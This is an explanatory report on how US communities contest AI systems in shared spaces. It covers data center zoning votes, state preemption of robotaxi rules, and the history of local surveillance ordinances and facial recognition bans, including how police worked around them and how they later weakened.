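# How local communities can contest AI systems deployed in their shared spaces

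## Who decides which AI systems may operate in a town or city

Towns and cities in the United States have very uneven power over the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that companies and public agencies bring into them. On 11 December 2025, the city council of Chandler, Arizona, voted unanimously against rezoning land (changing its permitted uses) for an AI data center, a building full of computers that train or run AI models. The city's planning commission had backed the rezoning 5–1 in October, and former US senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for it on the developer's behalf, according to Fox Business' *Arizona city unanimously rejects AI data center after residents' outcry* (2025). Without the rezoning, the developer could not build the data center.

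San Francisco cannot decide whether robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, may operate on its streets. Two state agencies issue the permits, and they did so over the city's objections. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency tells residents in its *Autonomous Vehicles (AVs) Policy* that the city "cannot revoke or limit those permits", and gives them addresses for sending feedback to the two state agencies.

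This difference comes from the laws that divide power between levels of government. Most of those laws are much older than robotaxis or data centers. The technology doesn't explain the difference, since a robotaxi is, if anything, a more constant presence in a neighborhood than a data center.

### Where local power comes from

The US Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states and does not mention cities, so each state decides what its cities may do. *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, traces the law on city powers to John F. Dillon, chief justice of Iowa's supreme court, who wrote in 1868 that cities draw their powers "wholly from" the state legislature. Under Dillon's rule, a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those that such a grant necessarily implies, and those the city could not do its job without.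 If it is unclear whether a city has a power, the court decides against the city.

Home rule arose in reaction to Dillon's rule. It is a general power, granted by the state, to govern local affairs without asking permission each time, and it has two main forms. The older form, which Missouri adopted in 1875, gives cities authority over "municipal affairs" and protects those affairs from the legislature, but judges decide what counts as municipal and have often read the word narrowly. The newer form, which dates from a model constitution of 1953 and is now more common, lets a city do nearly anything the legislature itself could do, until the legislature forbids it. This gives cities broader power but much less protection from the legislature. Dillon's practice of resolving doubts against the city has survived under both forms.

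*Article XI Local Government* of California's constitution lets a city with its own charter make and enforce ordinances on municipal affairs. It also allows every city and county to pass local regulations "not in conflict with general laws". The California Attorney General names this clause as the source of local control over land use, which the state has traditionally left to cities and counties. Zoning is the most important form of that control for data centers.

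A city also has powers as an owner, buyer and employer. It chooses what equipment to buy, directs its police department, allocates curb space and decides what may stand on city property. These powers are easy to overlook because they don't involve regulating anyone else. For example, a city can decline to buy cameras for its police department because no company has a right to the sale.

Robotaxis are an exception because the *California Constitution* also bars cities from regulating any matter that the legislature has handed to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Government Technology's *Robotaxis escape local regulation in California* explains that the commission oversees ride-hailing firms such as Uber and Lyft but not ordinary taxis. A California city can therefore regulate taxis with human drivers but not robotaxis.

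### How a higher government overrides a local rule

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides or forbids a lower level's rules on a subject. States preempt cities, and the federal government preempts both.

Express preemption means that the higher law explicitly forbids local rules. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* (2025), for example, no city or county may impose "a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both laws, or when the local law obstructs the purpose of the higher one. In *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), a federal court in Massachusetts struck down city drone rules that amounted to a ban on flying without the landowner's permission, because Congress had ordered regulators to open the airspace to drones. Field preemption applies, even without a conflict, when the higher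 government has regulated a subject so thoroughly that a court infers it meant to be the only regulator. The US Supreme Court struck down a California city's night curfew on jets on this ground in *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal, Inc* (1973).

A city whose rule is struck down for conflicting with federal law can try again with a narrower one, as the judge in the Newton case told the city. He also left in place the parts of the ordinance that nobody had challenged, including a ban on using drones for surveillance. He rejected the claim that federal law leaves no room for local regulation, citing Federal Aviation Administration guidance that generally leaves land use, zoning, privacy and law enforcement to states and localities. The guidance applies only to drones, but those four areas include most of the grounds on which cities have resisted facial recognition and data centers.

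Express preemption is much harder to get around. Between 1933 and 1982, seventeen states added clauses to their constitutions to protect local autonomy, many of them telling judges to read local powers generously. *Home Rule Reinforcement* finds that these clauses have had moderate success where the law is ambiguous but are ill-suited to statutes that explicitly restrict cities, which legislatures increasingly pass. Some legislatures also penalize local officials for keeping forbidden rules in place. Sinema raised the prospect of federal preemption too, telling Chandler's planning commission that the city could still choose how data centers came, but "when federal preemption comes, we'll no longer have that privilege."

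### The channels open to residents

A channel is any way residents or their local government can stop, delay or shape a deployment. Seven channels recur in disputes over AI systems, and some are much stronger than others.

At a public hearing, residents speak or write to a body before it decides. Their comments can influence the decision but can't veto it, so a hearing's value depends on who hears them. Chandler received more than 200 comments against the data center rezoning and fewer than a dozen for it, according to Techstrong IT's *Arizona city rejects data center highlighting local pushback*, and the council that received them had the deciding vote. San Francisco officials have had to use hearings as any resident would. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority lists testimony to the DMV in January and July 2023 and several filings at the CPUC. In *Resolution No. 26-16* (2025),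 it noted that state regulators had not adopted its advice on transparency, performance standards and gradual deployment.

A ban lets a city veto a use outright, but only within city limits. Peak of Ohio's *Urbana City Council reverses data center zoning change* describes how Urbana, Ohio, imposed a ban through its zoning code by reversing a 2025 amendment that had allowed data centers in a light manufacturing district. Tucson's council rejected a data center known as Project Blue in August 2025, but the developer had already agreed to buy 290 acres of county land and could still look for a site outside the city, according to AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025).

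Permit conditions are binding requirements attached to an approval, such as a noise limit or a cap on fleet size. They shape a project without stopping it, and only the body that grants the approval can attach them. An applicant who could go elsewhere has leverage over these conditions. A developer seeking rezoning in San Marcos, Texas, argued that if the city refused, the site's power supply would go to a rival project outside the city, without the environmental controls and water restrictions he was offering, the San Marcos Daily Record reported. He stood to gain from making that argument, but the Tucson case suggests that such threats are sometimes real.

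Opponents of a decision can ask a court to overturn it. A win can void an approval, so a lawsuit can act as a veto. But judges rule on whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was wise, and the losing agency can often decide again. A lawsuit is more likely to delay a project than to stop it. Developers also use the courts. After East Vincent Township, Pennsylvania, unanimously rejected a 1.9-million-square-foot data center in May 2026, the developer planned to appeal, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

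A moratorium temporarily stops officials from accepting or approving a given kind of application, giving them time to write lasting rules. Cleveland's pause on new standalone data centers lasts three months and may be extended for three more (*Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers*, 2026). Charlotte, North Carolina, paused only new development, for 150 days, and exempted projects it had already approved (Fahey, *Data center pause highlights growth debate*, 2026).

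An initiative puts a law drafted by citizens to a vote, and a referendum lets voters approve or overturn a law or decision of their government. Voters can use either to block an AI system, even if the council supports it. But local voters generally have no more power than their city, so a rule that the state has preempted can't be enforced even if a large majority votes for it.

Street protest has no legal force. Protesters can block a vehicle or a building site for a while, but otherwise protest works only by changing what the officials with a vote are willing to approve.

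### Being consulted and holding power

The gap between Chandler's hearing and San Francisco's is an old subject in city planning. Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, sorted the ways in which American officials involved residents in federal urban programs into eight rungs, by how much power each gave them over the result:

| Rungs, from the bottom | Arnstein's grouping |
| --- | --- |
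| Manipulation, therapy | Nonparticipation: officials set out to "educate" or "cure" residents |
| Informing, consultation, placation | Tokenism: residents hear, speak or advise, and officials decide |
| Partnership, delegated power, citizen control | Citizen power: residents negotiate, hold a majority or run the program |

Arnstein put public hearings on the consultation rung, along with surveys and neighborhood meetings. She thought consultation could be a legitimate step, but on its own it was a "window-dressing ritual". At one meeting in New Haven, an official told 300 residents that their attendance was participation in planning, then asked for a show of hands on whether they favored a health clinic. In Philadelphia, residents threatened to protest against the city's grant application, rewrote its section on participation, and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and the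 right to review plans before the council saw them. A citizen veto sits one rung above that arrangement, under delegated power. The city council always kept the final say in the federal Model Cities scheme, so none of its programs reached the top rung.

For AI systems, the ladder has to be applied both to residents' influence over their city and to the city's influence over the state. Chandler's residents were only consulted, but by a council that they elect and that could refuse. In San Francisco, the city government is itself only consulted, so its residents are a step further from the decision. Arnstein warned that the ladder is a simplification, since a real one might have 150 rungs and neither residents nor officials form a single bloc. It is still used, however. In *The Arnstein Gap* (2025), Bailey and Grossardt revisit how they have used it since 2006 to measure directly how people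 perceive their part in public decisions.

Power is all that the ladder measures, and a community can hold a veto and still use it blindly, or too late, or on the wrong thing. Meaningful oversight is a more demanding standard, with five tests:

1. It comes before deployment, while a refusal costs little and nobody yet depends on the system.
2. The people deciding have the information they need, and someone of their own to explain it. Arnstein described residents who endorsed a new service center and learned only after it opened that they had lacked advisers to read the fine print.
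3. It carries the power to refuse or to set conditions. Consultation alone fails here.
4. Somebody enforces it. Until April 2026 the DMV could answer a breach of its robotaxi rules only by suspending or revoking a permit, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), a drastic step for a small fault. It can now also cut a company's fleet, area or hours, and local authorities can issue notices of noncompliance when a car breaks traffic law, though any penalty on the permit remains the state's decision.
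5. It reaches how the AI system behaves. Chandler's opponents talked about water, electricity, noise and strain on infrastructure. A council can win on every one of those points without touching what the models inside the building do.

### Two starting points

Behind most of these disputes lie two views about who ought to decide, and each has a serious case.

One argument for local control is that the people who bear the effects should decide. Hendershot and Conklin (2024), in *Cal Cities-sponsored bill puts local officials in the driver's seat*, made this argument for local robotaxi rules, citing incidents in which driverless cars blocked emergency vehicles, interfered with firefighting and halted traffic. City fire crews and bus drivers deal with these failures and know on which streets a stalled car does the most harm. The Cal Cities-sponsored bill would have let cities of 250,000 people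 or more regulate robotaxi services, according to its official analysis (*SB 915*, 2024). The National League of Cities (2020) has gone further, proposing that state constitutions presume against any state preemption of local law.

Opponents of local control argue that local vetoes can block benefits that reach far beyond one town. A robotaxi trip may cross several city boundaries, and a data center serves users who live elsewhere. Each town weighs all of its own noise and traffic against a small share of the benefit, so every town may refuse something that would leave them all better off. The Robot Report noted that opponents of the California bill feared it would tie up robotaxi companies in red tape. According to California Insider's *California Bill Allowing Local Regulation of Driverless Cars Is Amended, Then Shelved*, members of the legislature's transportation committee conceded "legitimate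 concerns" about the state regulators but said the solution was not to replace state regulation with local regulation. Opposition also comes from inside towns. Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026) reports that a union representative in Lansing, Michigan, said a data center moratorium could hurt the local economy, and that some residents worried it would push developers to other cities.

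Each side also tends to distrust the other's level of government, but neither side's distrust settles who should license robotaxis. The disagreement dates from the beginnings of the law. Dillon wanted to restrain city governments that he thought were extravagant and prone to favoring private interests, while the home rule reformers wanted to protect cities from exploitation by state officials.

Who should decide depends largely on how far the effects spread. The case for a local decision is good when the harm stays close to its source, like the noise of a cooling plant. It is weaker when a refusal would only move the project across a boundary, because the town may still bear some of the burden and lose the chance to set conditions. In land use, California has occasionally handled this problem by giving a regional body power over the whole affected area, as it did for San Francisco Bay, Lake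 Tahoe and the coast. The Attorney General describes these three as "notable departures from the norm".

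## 2016 to 2021: cities require approval for surveillance technology and ban facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database to suggest who the person is. A detective might take a still from a shop's camera, run it against a collection of mugshots and get a list of possible matches. In the disputes that began around 2016, it was usually the city's own police department that used the software, so a council could act through its powers as buyer and employer.

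Few councils had used those powers on surveillance, partly because they did not know what equipment the police had. *Let There Be Light*, a September 2016 post by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gave the example of Baltimore, where police had filmed the whole city from planes without telling the public or its elected officials. Even councils that voted on the spending often knew little about it. Joe Simitian, a supervisor in Santa Clara County, California, said his board had approved budgets for years "without asking the most basic of questions", such as what information the county was collecting and about whom.

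### The model law and its first adopter

Campaigners proposed a surveillance ordinance, a local law requiring an elected body to approve police or city surveillance technology before anyone buys or uses it. In November 2014, the ACLU's California affiliates published a template, the *Model Surveillance & Community Safety Ordinance* (ACLU of Northern California, 2014). It requires an agency to get the council's approval at a public hearing before it seeks funds for a technology, acquires it, puts it to a new use or agrees to share it with an outside body. Approval has to come before the agency seeks funds because police can also get equipment through grants and gifts, which a council might never see in a budget. The template lets any person sue over a violation and makes a willful violation a crime punishable by up to six months in jail.

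Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, was the first to adopt such a law. Its board gave final approval on 21 June 2016, according to the county's page on *Surveillance technology*. Three months later, the ACLU and 16 other national organizations launched a campaign for similar laws in 11 cities. The county acknowledged in *Cutting-edge surveillance ordinance approved for County of Santa Clara* that the sheriff and the district attorney had resisted. California law forbids a county board to obstruct their investigations, so where rejecting their plans would do that, Santa Clara County's *Surveillance-Technology and Community-Safety* (2016) allows the board only to "receive and discuss" the plans. A resident must give the county 90 days to fix a violation before suing, and can recover at most $7,500 in lawyers' fees.

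Santa Clara's law listed facial recognition, drones and license plate readers among its examples of surveillance technology, but it did not ban anything. Simitian stressed that the county was only creating a process for asking questions in time.

Similar laws spread partly because the same people helped write them. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, helped draft ordinances for Santa Clara, Davis, Berkeley, Oakland, Palo Alto and the regional rail system BART, according to Golden Gate Xpress. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later compared the first 18 such laws. New York City's was among the weakest, because the city council has limited legal control over the police department. The police there must publish their plans and take comments for 45 days, but the council cannot refuse a technology, so residents and the council both have what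 Arnstein calls consultation.

### How San Francisco's approval process works

San Francisco's 2019 law required approval for surveillance technology and banned facial recognition. The city's legislature, the Board of Supervisors, first voted for it 8–1 on 14 May, with two members absent. KQED reported that the supervisors did not debate the ban that day and instead discussed the burden on city agencies. The police expected to need two to four employees for the paperwork over the next year or so, according to the trade group sf.citi's notes of the meeting, *Surveillance Legislation* (2019). A transit official said that bus and train riders and drivers would be at risk if the board rejected the agency's policies. Catherine Stefani, a former prosecutor and the only supervisor to vote no, worried about "politicizing these decisions".

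The board passed the ordinance 10–1 on 21 May, but its sponsor, Aaron Peskin, had the file duplicated so that members could keep amending it, as the *Board of Supervisors Meeting Minutes* (2019) record. The amended version passed on 4 June, again 10–1, and took effect without the mayor's signature. It added chapter 19B to San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Administrative Code* (2019) and covers a wide range of equipment, including license plate readers, gunshot detectors, body cameras and software that forecasts crime. The process runs as follows:

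1. **Inventory.** Within 60 days of the law taking effect, each department lists the surveillance technology it already has, and the city publishes the list.
2. **Impact report.** A department that wants a technology describes how it works, its purpose, its cost, where it might go and what it could do to civil liberties. The report must also cover other governments' experience with it, including failures and abuses.
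3. **Use policy.** The city's Committee on Information Technology uses the report to draft a policy. This sets out which uses the city allows and forbids, who may see the data, how long the department keeps it, which agencies may receive it and how residents can complain.
4. **Public hearing.** The committee considers the policy in public and recommends that the board adopt, change or reject it. The department must post the report and the proposed policy at least 30 days before the board's own public meeting.
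5. **Board vote.** The supervisors approve the policy by ordinance. They are supposed to do so only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the policy protects civil rights and the technology will not fall more heavily on any one community.
6. **Annual report.** The department reports each year on how it used the technology, with whom it shared data, what complaints it received, what it spent and whether the technology worked. The city's controller carries out a separate yearly audit.
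7. **Right to sue.** Any person can ask a court to enforce the law, after giving the city 30 days to correct the violation. A winner recovers reasonable lawyers' fees.

The law also bars the city's purchasing officer from acquiring surveillance technology unless the board has set aside money for it under these rules.

On paper, this process meets all five tests of meaningful oversight for new technology. The board decides before deployment, has a written assessment to consider, and can refuse. Courts and auditors can check compliance, and the use policy governs how a department operates the system as well as whether it may own one.

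The process is much weaker for technology that a city already has. The ACLU's template would make an agency stop using existing equipment if the council did not approve the agency's proposed policy within 60 days of receiving it. San Francisco's supervisors considered a similar rule with a 180-day limit, but the final text let departments keep using the equipment until the board acted, so departments lost nothing if a review was unfinished. In October 2025, San Francisco's *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* counted 31 technologies from 2019 that still had no approved policy.

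The choice of reviewers may also matter. San Francisco's technology committee had 13 department heads and two members of the public. Oakland gave the same job to a commission of volunteer residents with an interest in privacy. EFF declined to say which model was better. Officials bring time and expertise, but they may hesitate to turn down a colleague's request.

San Francisco also allowed exemptions. A department can use unapproved technology for up to seven days in an emergency involving imminent danger of death or serious injury, and must then report to the board. The district attorney and the sheriff, but not the police department, can skip the approval process if they certify that they need a technology for an investigation or prosecution. They must also explain how the rules would obstruct that work, or declare that the explanation itself would obstruct it.

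### The ban on facial recognition

A single subsection of chapter 19B makes it unlawful for any department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition, or information obtained from it. The ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the chapter, so no impact report or use policy can authorize the software, and the supervisors would have to change the law to allow it.

Peskin presented the ban as a "narrow exception" in a law about accountability, according to Piedmont Exedra's *SF Supes vote to ban facial recognition technology* (2019). The ordinance singles out this technology because, according to its findings, the danger to civil rights "substantially outweighs its purported benefits". In effect, the supervisors applied the cost-benefit test a single time, to cover every possible use, and wrote the result into law. The ACLU later offered other cities a similar ban as an optional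 addition to its model bill, so a council could adopt the approval process without the ban.

Because the ban also covers "information obtained from" the software, San Francisco's police can't get around it by asking a neighboring force to run a search. City departments may not request such results, and if they receive one by accident, they must log it in their annual report. The ban doesn't apply to private businesses, residents or federal agencies, and it exempts federally regulated facilities at the airport and port.

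The first version was also too broad. It barred departments from possessing any device with built-in facial recognition, including ordinary office equipment, even if nobody used the feature. In December 2019 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11–0 to allow such devices if the manufacturer had installed the feature, the city could not remove it and the department had not bought the device for facial recognition. The same amendment barred lawsuits over violations that the city corrected within 30 days of receiving notice.

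### Other cities vary the ban

Oakland's council voted unanimously on 16 July 2019 to ban city use of facial recognition. It was the third US city to do so, after San Francisco and Somerville, Massachusetts, according to ABC7 News' *Oakland bans city use of facial recognition tech* (2019). The ordinance still needed a second vote, which Techwire reported was due on 17 September. Oakland already had one of the country's strictest approval laws for surveillance technology. The council must find that no alternative that is cheaper or less harmful to civil liberties would do the job, and people the city surveils unlawfully can claim damages.

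Boston banned facial recognition without first creating an approval process for surveillance technology. Two councilors introduced the ordinance in May 2020, and the council passed it unanimously on 24 June, after one hearing and one working session. According to ACLU's *Boston Bans Face Recognition Surveillance* (2020), five other Massachusetts communities already had bans. The text in Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020) covers contractors and vendors as well as employees, and lets any person sue without giving the city time to fix the violation. It also bars evidence gathered in breach of the ban from the city's own proceedings. Police may still use a match to investigate a specific crime if neither the city nor anyone acting for the city produced or requested the match. An outside agency can therefore volunteer a match, and a resident may have difficulty showing that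 an officer asked for it.

The Boston police did not fight for facial recognition. At a hearing that Commissioner William Gross attended, the committee learned that the department did not use the technology because it was unreliable. The police wanted to protect BriefCam, a program that summarizes video and picks out objects, and said they could switch off its facial recognition. A technology is easier to ban before a police department depends on it, and Boston's council was able to act at that stage.

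Portland, Oregon, went further than any of these cities. On 9 September 2020 its council unanimously passed two ordinances, the City of Portland announced. One barred city bureaus from using facial recognition, effective immediately. The other barred private entities from using it in places open to the public from 1 January 2021. The law firm Hunton called this the first such ban in the country and said it covered places such as stores, restaurants and hotels. A business that broke the rule risked a lawsuit and damages of up to $1,000 a day, according to *Time to Face the Country's Strictest Facial Recognition Law* (2020), a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie.

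Portland could not base its second ordinance on its powers as a buyer and employer, because the ordinance regulated other people's property, as a zoning or health rule does. A business has an interest in asking a court or legislature to remove such a rule. A police department is in a weaker position to do so, since it answers to the city that made the rule.

In November 2020, voters in Portland, Maine, strengthened the council's unanimous ban on city use of facial recognition by adding a right to sue and penalties, according to EPIC's *Portland, Maine Votes to Add Teeth to Ban on Facial Recognition* (2020). The initiative passed by 65% to 35%, and Mainebiz reported that the council could not change the result for five years, although the voters could. This made it the city ban best protected against a council changing its mind, which later proved a real risk elsewhere, but it had no protection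 against the state.

### Accuracy, bias and tracking

Campaigners argued that facial recognition made more mistakes with some people's faces than with others'. Connecticut Public (2020), reporting on Boston's vote, cited a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about errors with darker-skinned women. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing gender is a different task from matching a face to a name in a database, so these results were only indirect evidence about police searches.

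The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that tests facial recognition, published more direct evidence in December 2019. It tested 189 algorithms on whether two photos showed the same person. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. The gap varied greatly between algorithms and was small for some of the most accurate. San Francisco, Somerville and Oakland had already voted when the results came out, and Boston and the two Portlands voted later. The leading algorithms in NIST's continuing tests have since become considerably more accurate, though false match rates still differ between groups.

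A false facial recognition match can put an innocent person in jail. Rebecca Kaplan, president of Oakland's council, warned in a report quoted by KHSU (2019) that misidentification could lead to "the misuse of force, false incarceration, and minority-based persecution". On the day of Boston's vote, the ACLU publicized the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Michigan police had wrongly arrested in front of his wife and daughters after a false match.

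Police agencies replied that cities should not ban the technology because it could improve with time and oversight. This was a reasonable argument against a ban based only on error rates. The NIST results showed that error rates depended heavily on the algorithm, and a city could have required a well-tested one and forbidden arrests based on a match alone. For a detective with a photograph and no name, even an imperfect list of candidates may be the only lead. PBS NewsHour's *San Francisco bans use of facial recognition technology by police* (2019) reported that Stefani voted against the city's law because she thought it could compromise public safety.

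But many campaigners objected to accurate systems too. Nathan Sheard of EFF told Boston's council that a face is "a unique marker that we cannot change", and that government use of facial recognition in public places would discourage people from protesting. The ACLU of Maine warned that police could track where people go and whom they meet, including at political and religious events. Boston councilor Ricardo Arroyo called face surveillance "a danger to all people, no matter the color of their skin", according to CBS Boston's *Boston City Council Approves Ban On Facial Recognition Technology*. More accurate software increases the danger because it can track more people more reliably.

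The tracking argument is strongest against live scanning of a city's cameras. It is weaker against a single search for a robbery suspect's face, which the bans also stopped city police from running. A council with approval powers could have allowed the single search and refused the live scanning, but it would have had to enforce that distinction year after year, and EFF feared that even councils with these powers could become "mere rubber stamps".

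## 2021 to 2026: how the facial recognition bans have worked in practice

Roughly 18 US cities had banned police use of facial recognition by the end of 2020, and five more municipalities did so in 2021. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* reported no new bans in 2022 or the first half of 2023. *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (Dave, 2022) linked the waning support for bans to a surge in crime and more lobbying by the software's developers.

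The bans already in force also had more loopholes than they appeared to. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and reported that police still saw ways to use the software.

### Officers ask other agencies to run searches

San Francisco's ban also covers searches by outside agencies, but MacMillan (2024), reporting for the Washington Post, found that the city's police had requested at least five such searches since the ban. Two officers asked a fusion center, an office that pools intelligence for several police forces, to identify suspects in robbery, assault and stabbing cases in 2020 and 2021. One of them also asked the police in nearby Daly City. None of the five searches produced a match.

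The department's spokesman said the requests violated the ordinance and the department had not authorized them. Internal investigators examined all five cases, but the spokesman would not say whether anyone had been disciplined. The city imposed no consequences on the department. The searches came to light through the annual report that the ordinance requires. Brian Hofer, a privacy advocate who helped draft several of the Bay Area's surveillance ordinances, gave the report to the Post and said the department was "not taking the facial recognition ban seriously."

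Austin, Texas, banned facial recognition in June 2020, and the ban also covered "information obtained" from it. Austin officers later discovered that police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away, had access to Clearview AI, which searches billions of images copied from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander police at least six times to ask for searches. In at least seven other cases, Leander police sent results without any clear request. One detective wrote that the robbery unit had referred him to a particular Leander officer, which suggests more than one or two people knew about the arrangement.

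Some of the Austin searches led to suspects. "That's him! Thank you very much," an officer replied to one set of photos, and prosecutors later charged the man with aggravated assault. An Austin police spokeswoman said that neither the department nor the city had ever authorized such searches, and that the department would investigate. In Austin, MacMillan had to rely on public records requests and confidential sources.

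The bans are harder to enforce when another agency provides a match without being asked. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told the Post that officers commonly sent other agencies "be on the lookout" fliers with suspects' photos, knowing that someone might run them through facial recognition and reply. The department's spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory." The Post did not settle the dispute, but unrequested matches do occur. In 2020 the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a fusion center, gave San Francisco police a facial recognition lead in a gun case. The police said they had not requested it and had identified the suspect by other means. The center's director said his analysts would not "just sit on it" if they identified a potential murder suspect.

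The counts of five and thirteen are minimums. Investigators rarely mention facial recognition in their reports, even where it is legal, and prosecutors in most places don't have to tell defendants about it because they treat a match as a lead, not evidence. A right to sue is of little use to someone who doesn't know about the search. When Pittsburgh passed its ban in 2020, councilman Ricky Burgess warned that the city was using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania, "and we have no control over ..." The city's police department says it doesn't use the technology.

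### New Orleans loosens its ban, then finds live alerts

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, although police had been using it for years, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Homicide reports then rose 67% in two years. On 21 July 2022 the council voted 4–2 to let police request searches when investigating violent crimes, according to Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022). Mayor LaToya Cantrell and several civic groups had supported the change. About a year after the first search under the new policy, the police had "little to show for it," according to Thompson's *One Year of New Orleans Police Department Facial Recognition Data* (2024), which cites Politico's analysis of the department's own figures.

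The 2022 rules allowed police to use facial recognition for searches in particular investigations but not as a "surveillance tool." Police received live alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer that operates more than 5,000 cameras in the city. More than 200 of them had facial recognition, according to *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025). French (2025) reported that for two years the system compared passersby with a list of wanted people and sent possible matches to officers through an app. Because the nonprofit bought the cameras, the council had no police purchase to review. According to the ACLU's account of the Washington Post's findings, the alerts played a role in dozens of arrests, and police did not disclose the alerts to the people they arrested.

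Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, a month before the Post's story appeared, after learning that some officers had downloaded the app. "We weren't sure it fully squared with the city's ordinance," she said in an interview quoted by ALT 92.3. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the system had violated the ordinance, which did not allow live facial recognition by a third party. The 2022 rules changed police practice, but only after two years, and because the chief chose to apply them.

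The pause applied only to the city's police. Louisiana State Police and federal agencies continued to receive alerts, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash*. People on Bourbon Street were therefore still subject to live facial recognition.

ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs* reported that Kirkpatrick favored a live facial recognition system run by the city, within limits, and that Project NOLA's cameras had helped in the search for ten men who escaped from the city's jail in May 2025. The council postponed a proposed ordinance authorizing live alerts several times, and its sponsor, council member Oliver Thomas, withdrew it in August 2025. His mayoral campaign told Axios that the ordinance needed more study, including of a new state law on federal immigration enforcement. Cities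 that build a list of faces for their own police also have to consider who else could demand access to it.

### Virginia drops its ban and San Francisco weakens its approval process

Virginia's statewide ban on local police use of facial recognition ended in July 2022, a year after the state approved it. A replacement law let departments use the software under conditions, including a minimum accuracy score in federal tests. The state legislature both imposed and removed the ban, so local residents had no vote on either decision.

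In San Francisco, voters made the change themselves. Mayor London Breed sponsored an initiative, Proposition E, which passed on 5 March 2024 by 120,529 votes to 102,288, or 54% to 46%, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E*. The legal text in San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024) changed the approval process for police surveillance technology as follows:

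| | Before | Since Proposition E |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New police technology | The Board of Supervisors approves a use policy first | Police may buy and use it, then submit a policy within a year |
| If the board does nothing | Police can't start using it | Police can keep using it |
| New public safety cameras | The Police Commission approves each location after a hearing | The police chief decides after a community meeting |
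| Drones | Chapter 19B, the surveillance ordinance, applies | Chapter 19B does not apply |

The second row matters most because a busy or divided board, which under the 2019 law left new equipment unused, now leaves it in use. The city's slow reviews of its older equipment suggest that these reviews may be slow too. Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco* reported that a member of Breed's staff told the supervisors the measure gave police "a one-year pilot period to experiment." A pilot can produce better evidence than an impact report written in advance, but by the time the board sees that evidence, the department has bought the equipment and grown used to it.

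Breed argued that the old rules kept officers from using cameras and drones in real time against shoplifting and car break-ins. Catherine Stefani, who had cast the only vote against the 2019 law, supported the measure. The ACLU of Northern California said the measure would let police track residents without safety policies, public input or oversight.

Proposition E left the wording of the facial recognition ban in chapter 19B unchanged but exempted public safety cameras and police drones from the whole chapter. According to the city's ballot summary, the cameras could include facial recognition. The ban therefore appears to still apply to a detective who wants to search for a face in a photograph, but no longer to the cameras and drones, which make live tracking possible. People who support a ban because of tracking would want nearly the reverse. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?*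 (2026) described the ban as "undercut into ineffectuality," which overstates the effect on photograph searches but is a fair worry about the cameras.

Until the end of 2026, the measure also requires eight votes on the eleven-member board to pass any new city restriction on police technology. From 1 January 2027, a simple majority is enough.

### What the approval laws changed

Researchers have mostly studied surveillance ordinances by reading the laws and the documents cities produced under them. In *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2019) focused on Seattle's 2017 ordinance and surveyed efforts in five other cities. They thought the required descriptions and public discussion could help reveal whether a system harmed some groups more than others. But in notable cases, city employees did not recognize that technologies under review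 used algorithms or machine learning. A council that relies on those employees for information can therefore approve a system without knowing that it uses AI.

*Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing* (Fidler, 2020) examined whether anybody was using the laws. Of the 14 places, seven showed active oversight and four did not. Two laws were too new to judge, and Fidler could not verify what had happened in Nashville. The inactive places tended to be smaller and may have had little new equipment to review. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had gone furthest, with approvals, revised policies and annual reports. San Francisco had so far only started reporting.

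Fidler also found that only three of the 14 laws banned nondisclosure agreements, in which a police department promises a vendor to keep its product secret. Such an agreement can defeat the purpose of a law meant to inform the council, and a city, as the customer, is well placed to refuse one.

In the early years, elected bodies rarely rejected surveillance proposals outright. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (Secure Justice, 2022) reviewed seven California jurisdictions and found that their elected bodies had permanently rejected only one proposal and had never ordered a department to stop using existing equipment. More often, residents and outside experts commented on a draft policy, staff amended it several times, and the elected body adopted it. The police chief in Davis said the council had approved most of what he asked for, and that the real goal had been to disclose what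 the police had.

These figures could mean that the reviews approved proposals without real scrutiny, as EFF had feared, or that departments learned to propose only what would pass. The amendments support the second explanation, at least in Oakland, where a transportation manager said the privacy commission had asked about issues his staff might have overlooked. The commission had also found policy violations and worked with staff to correct them.

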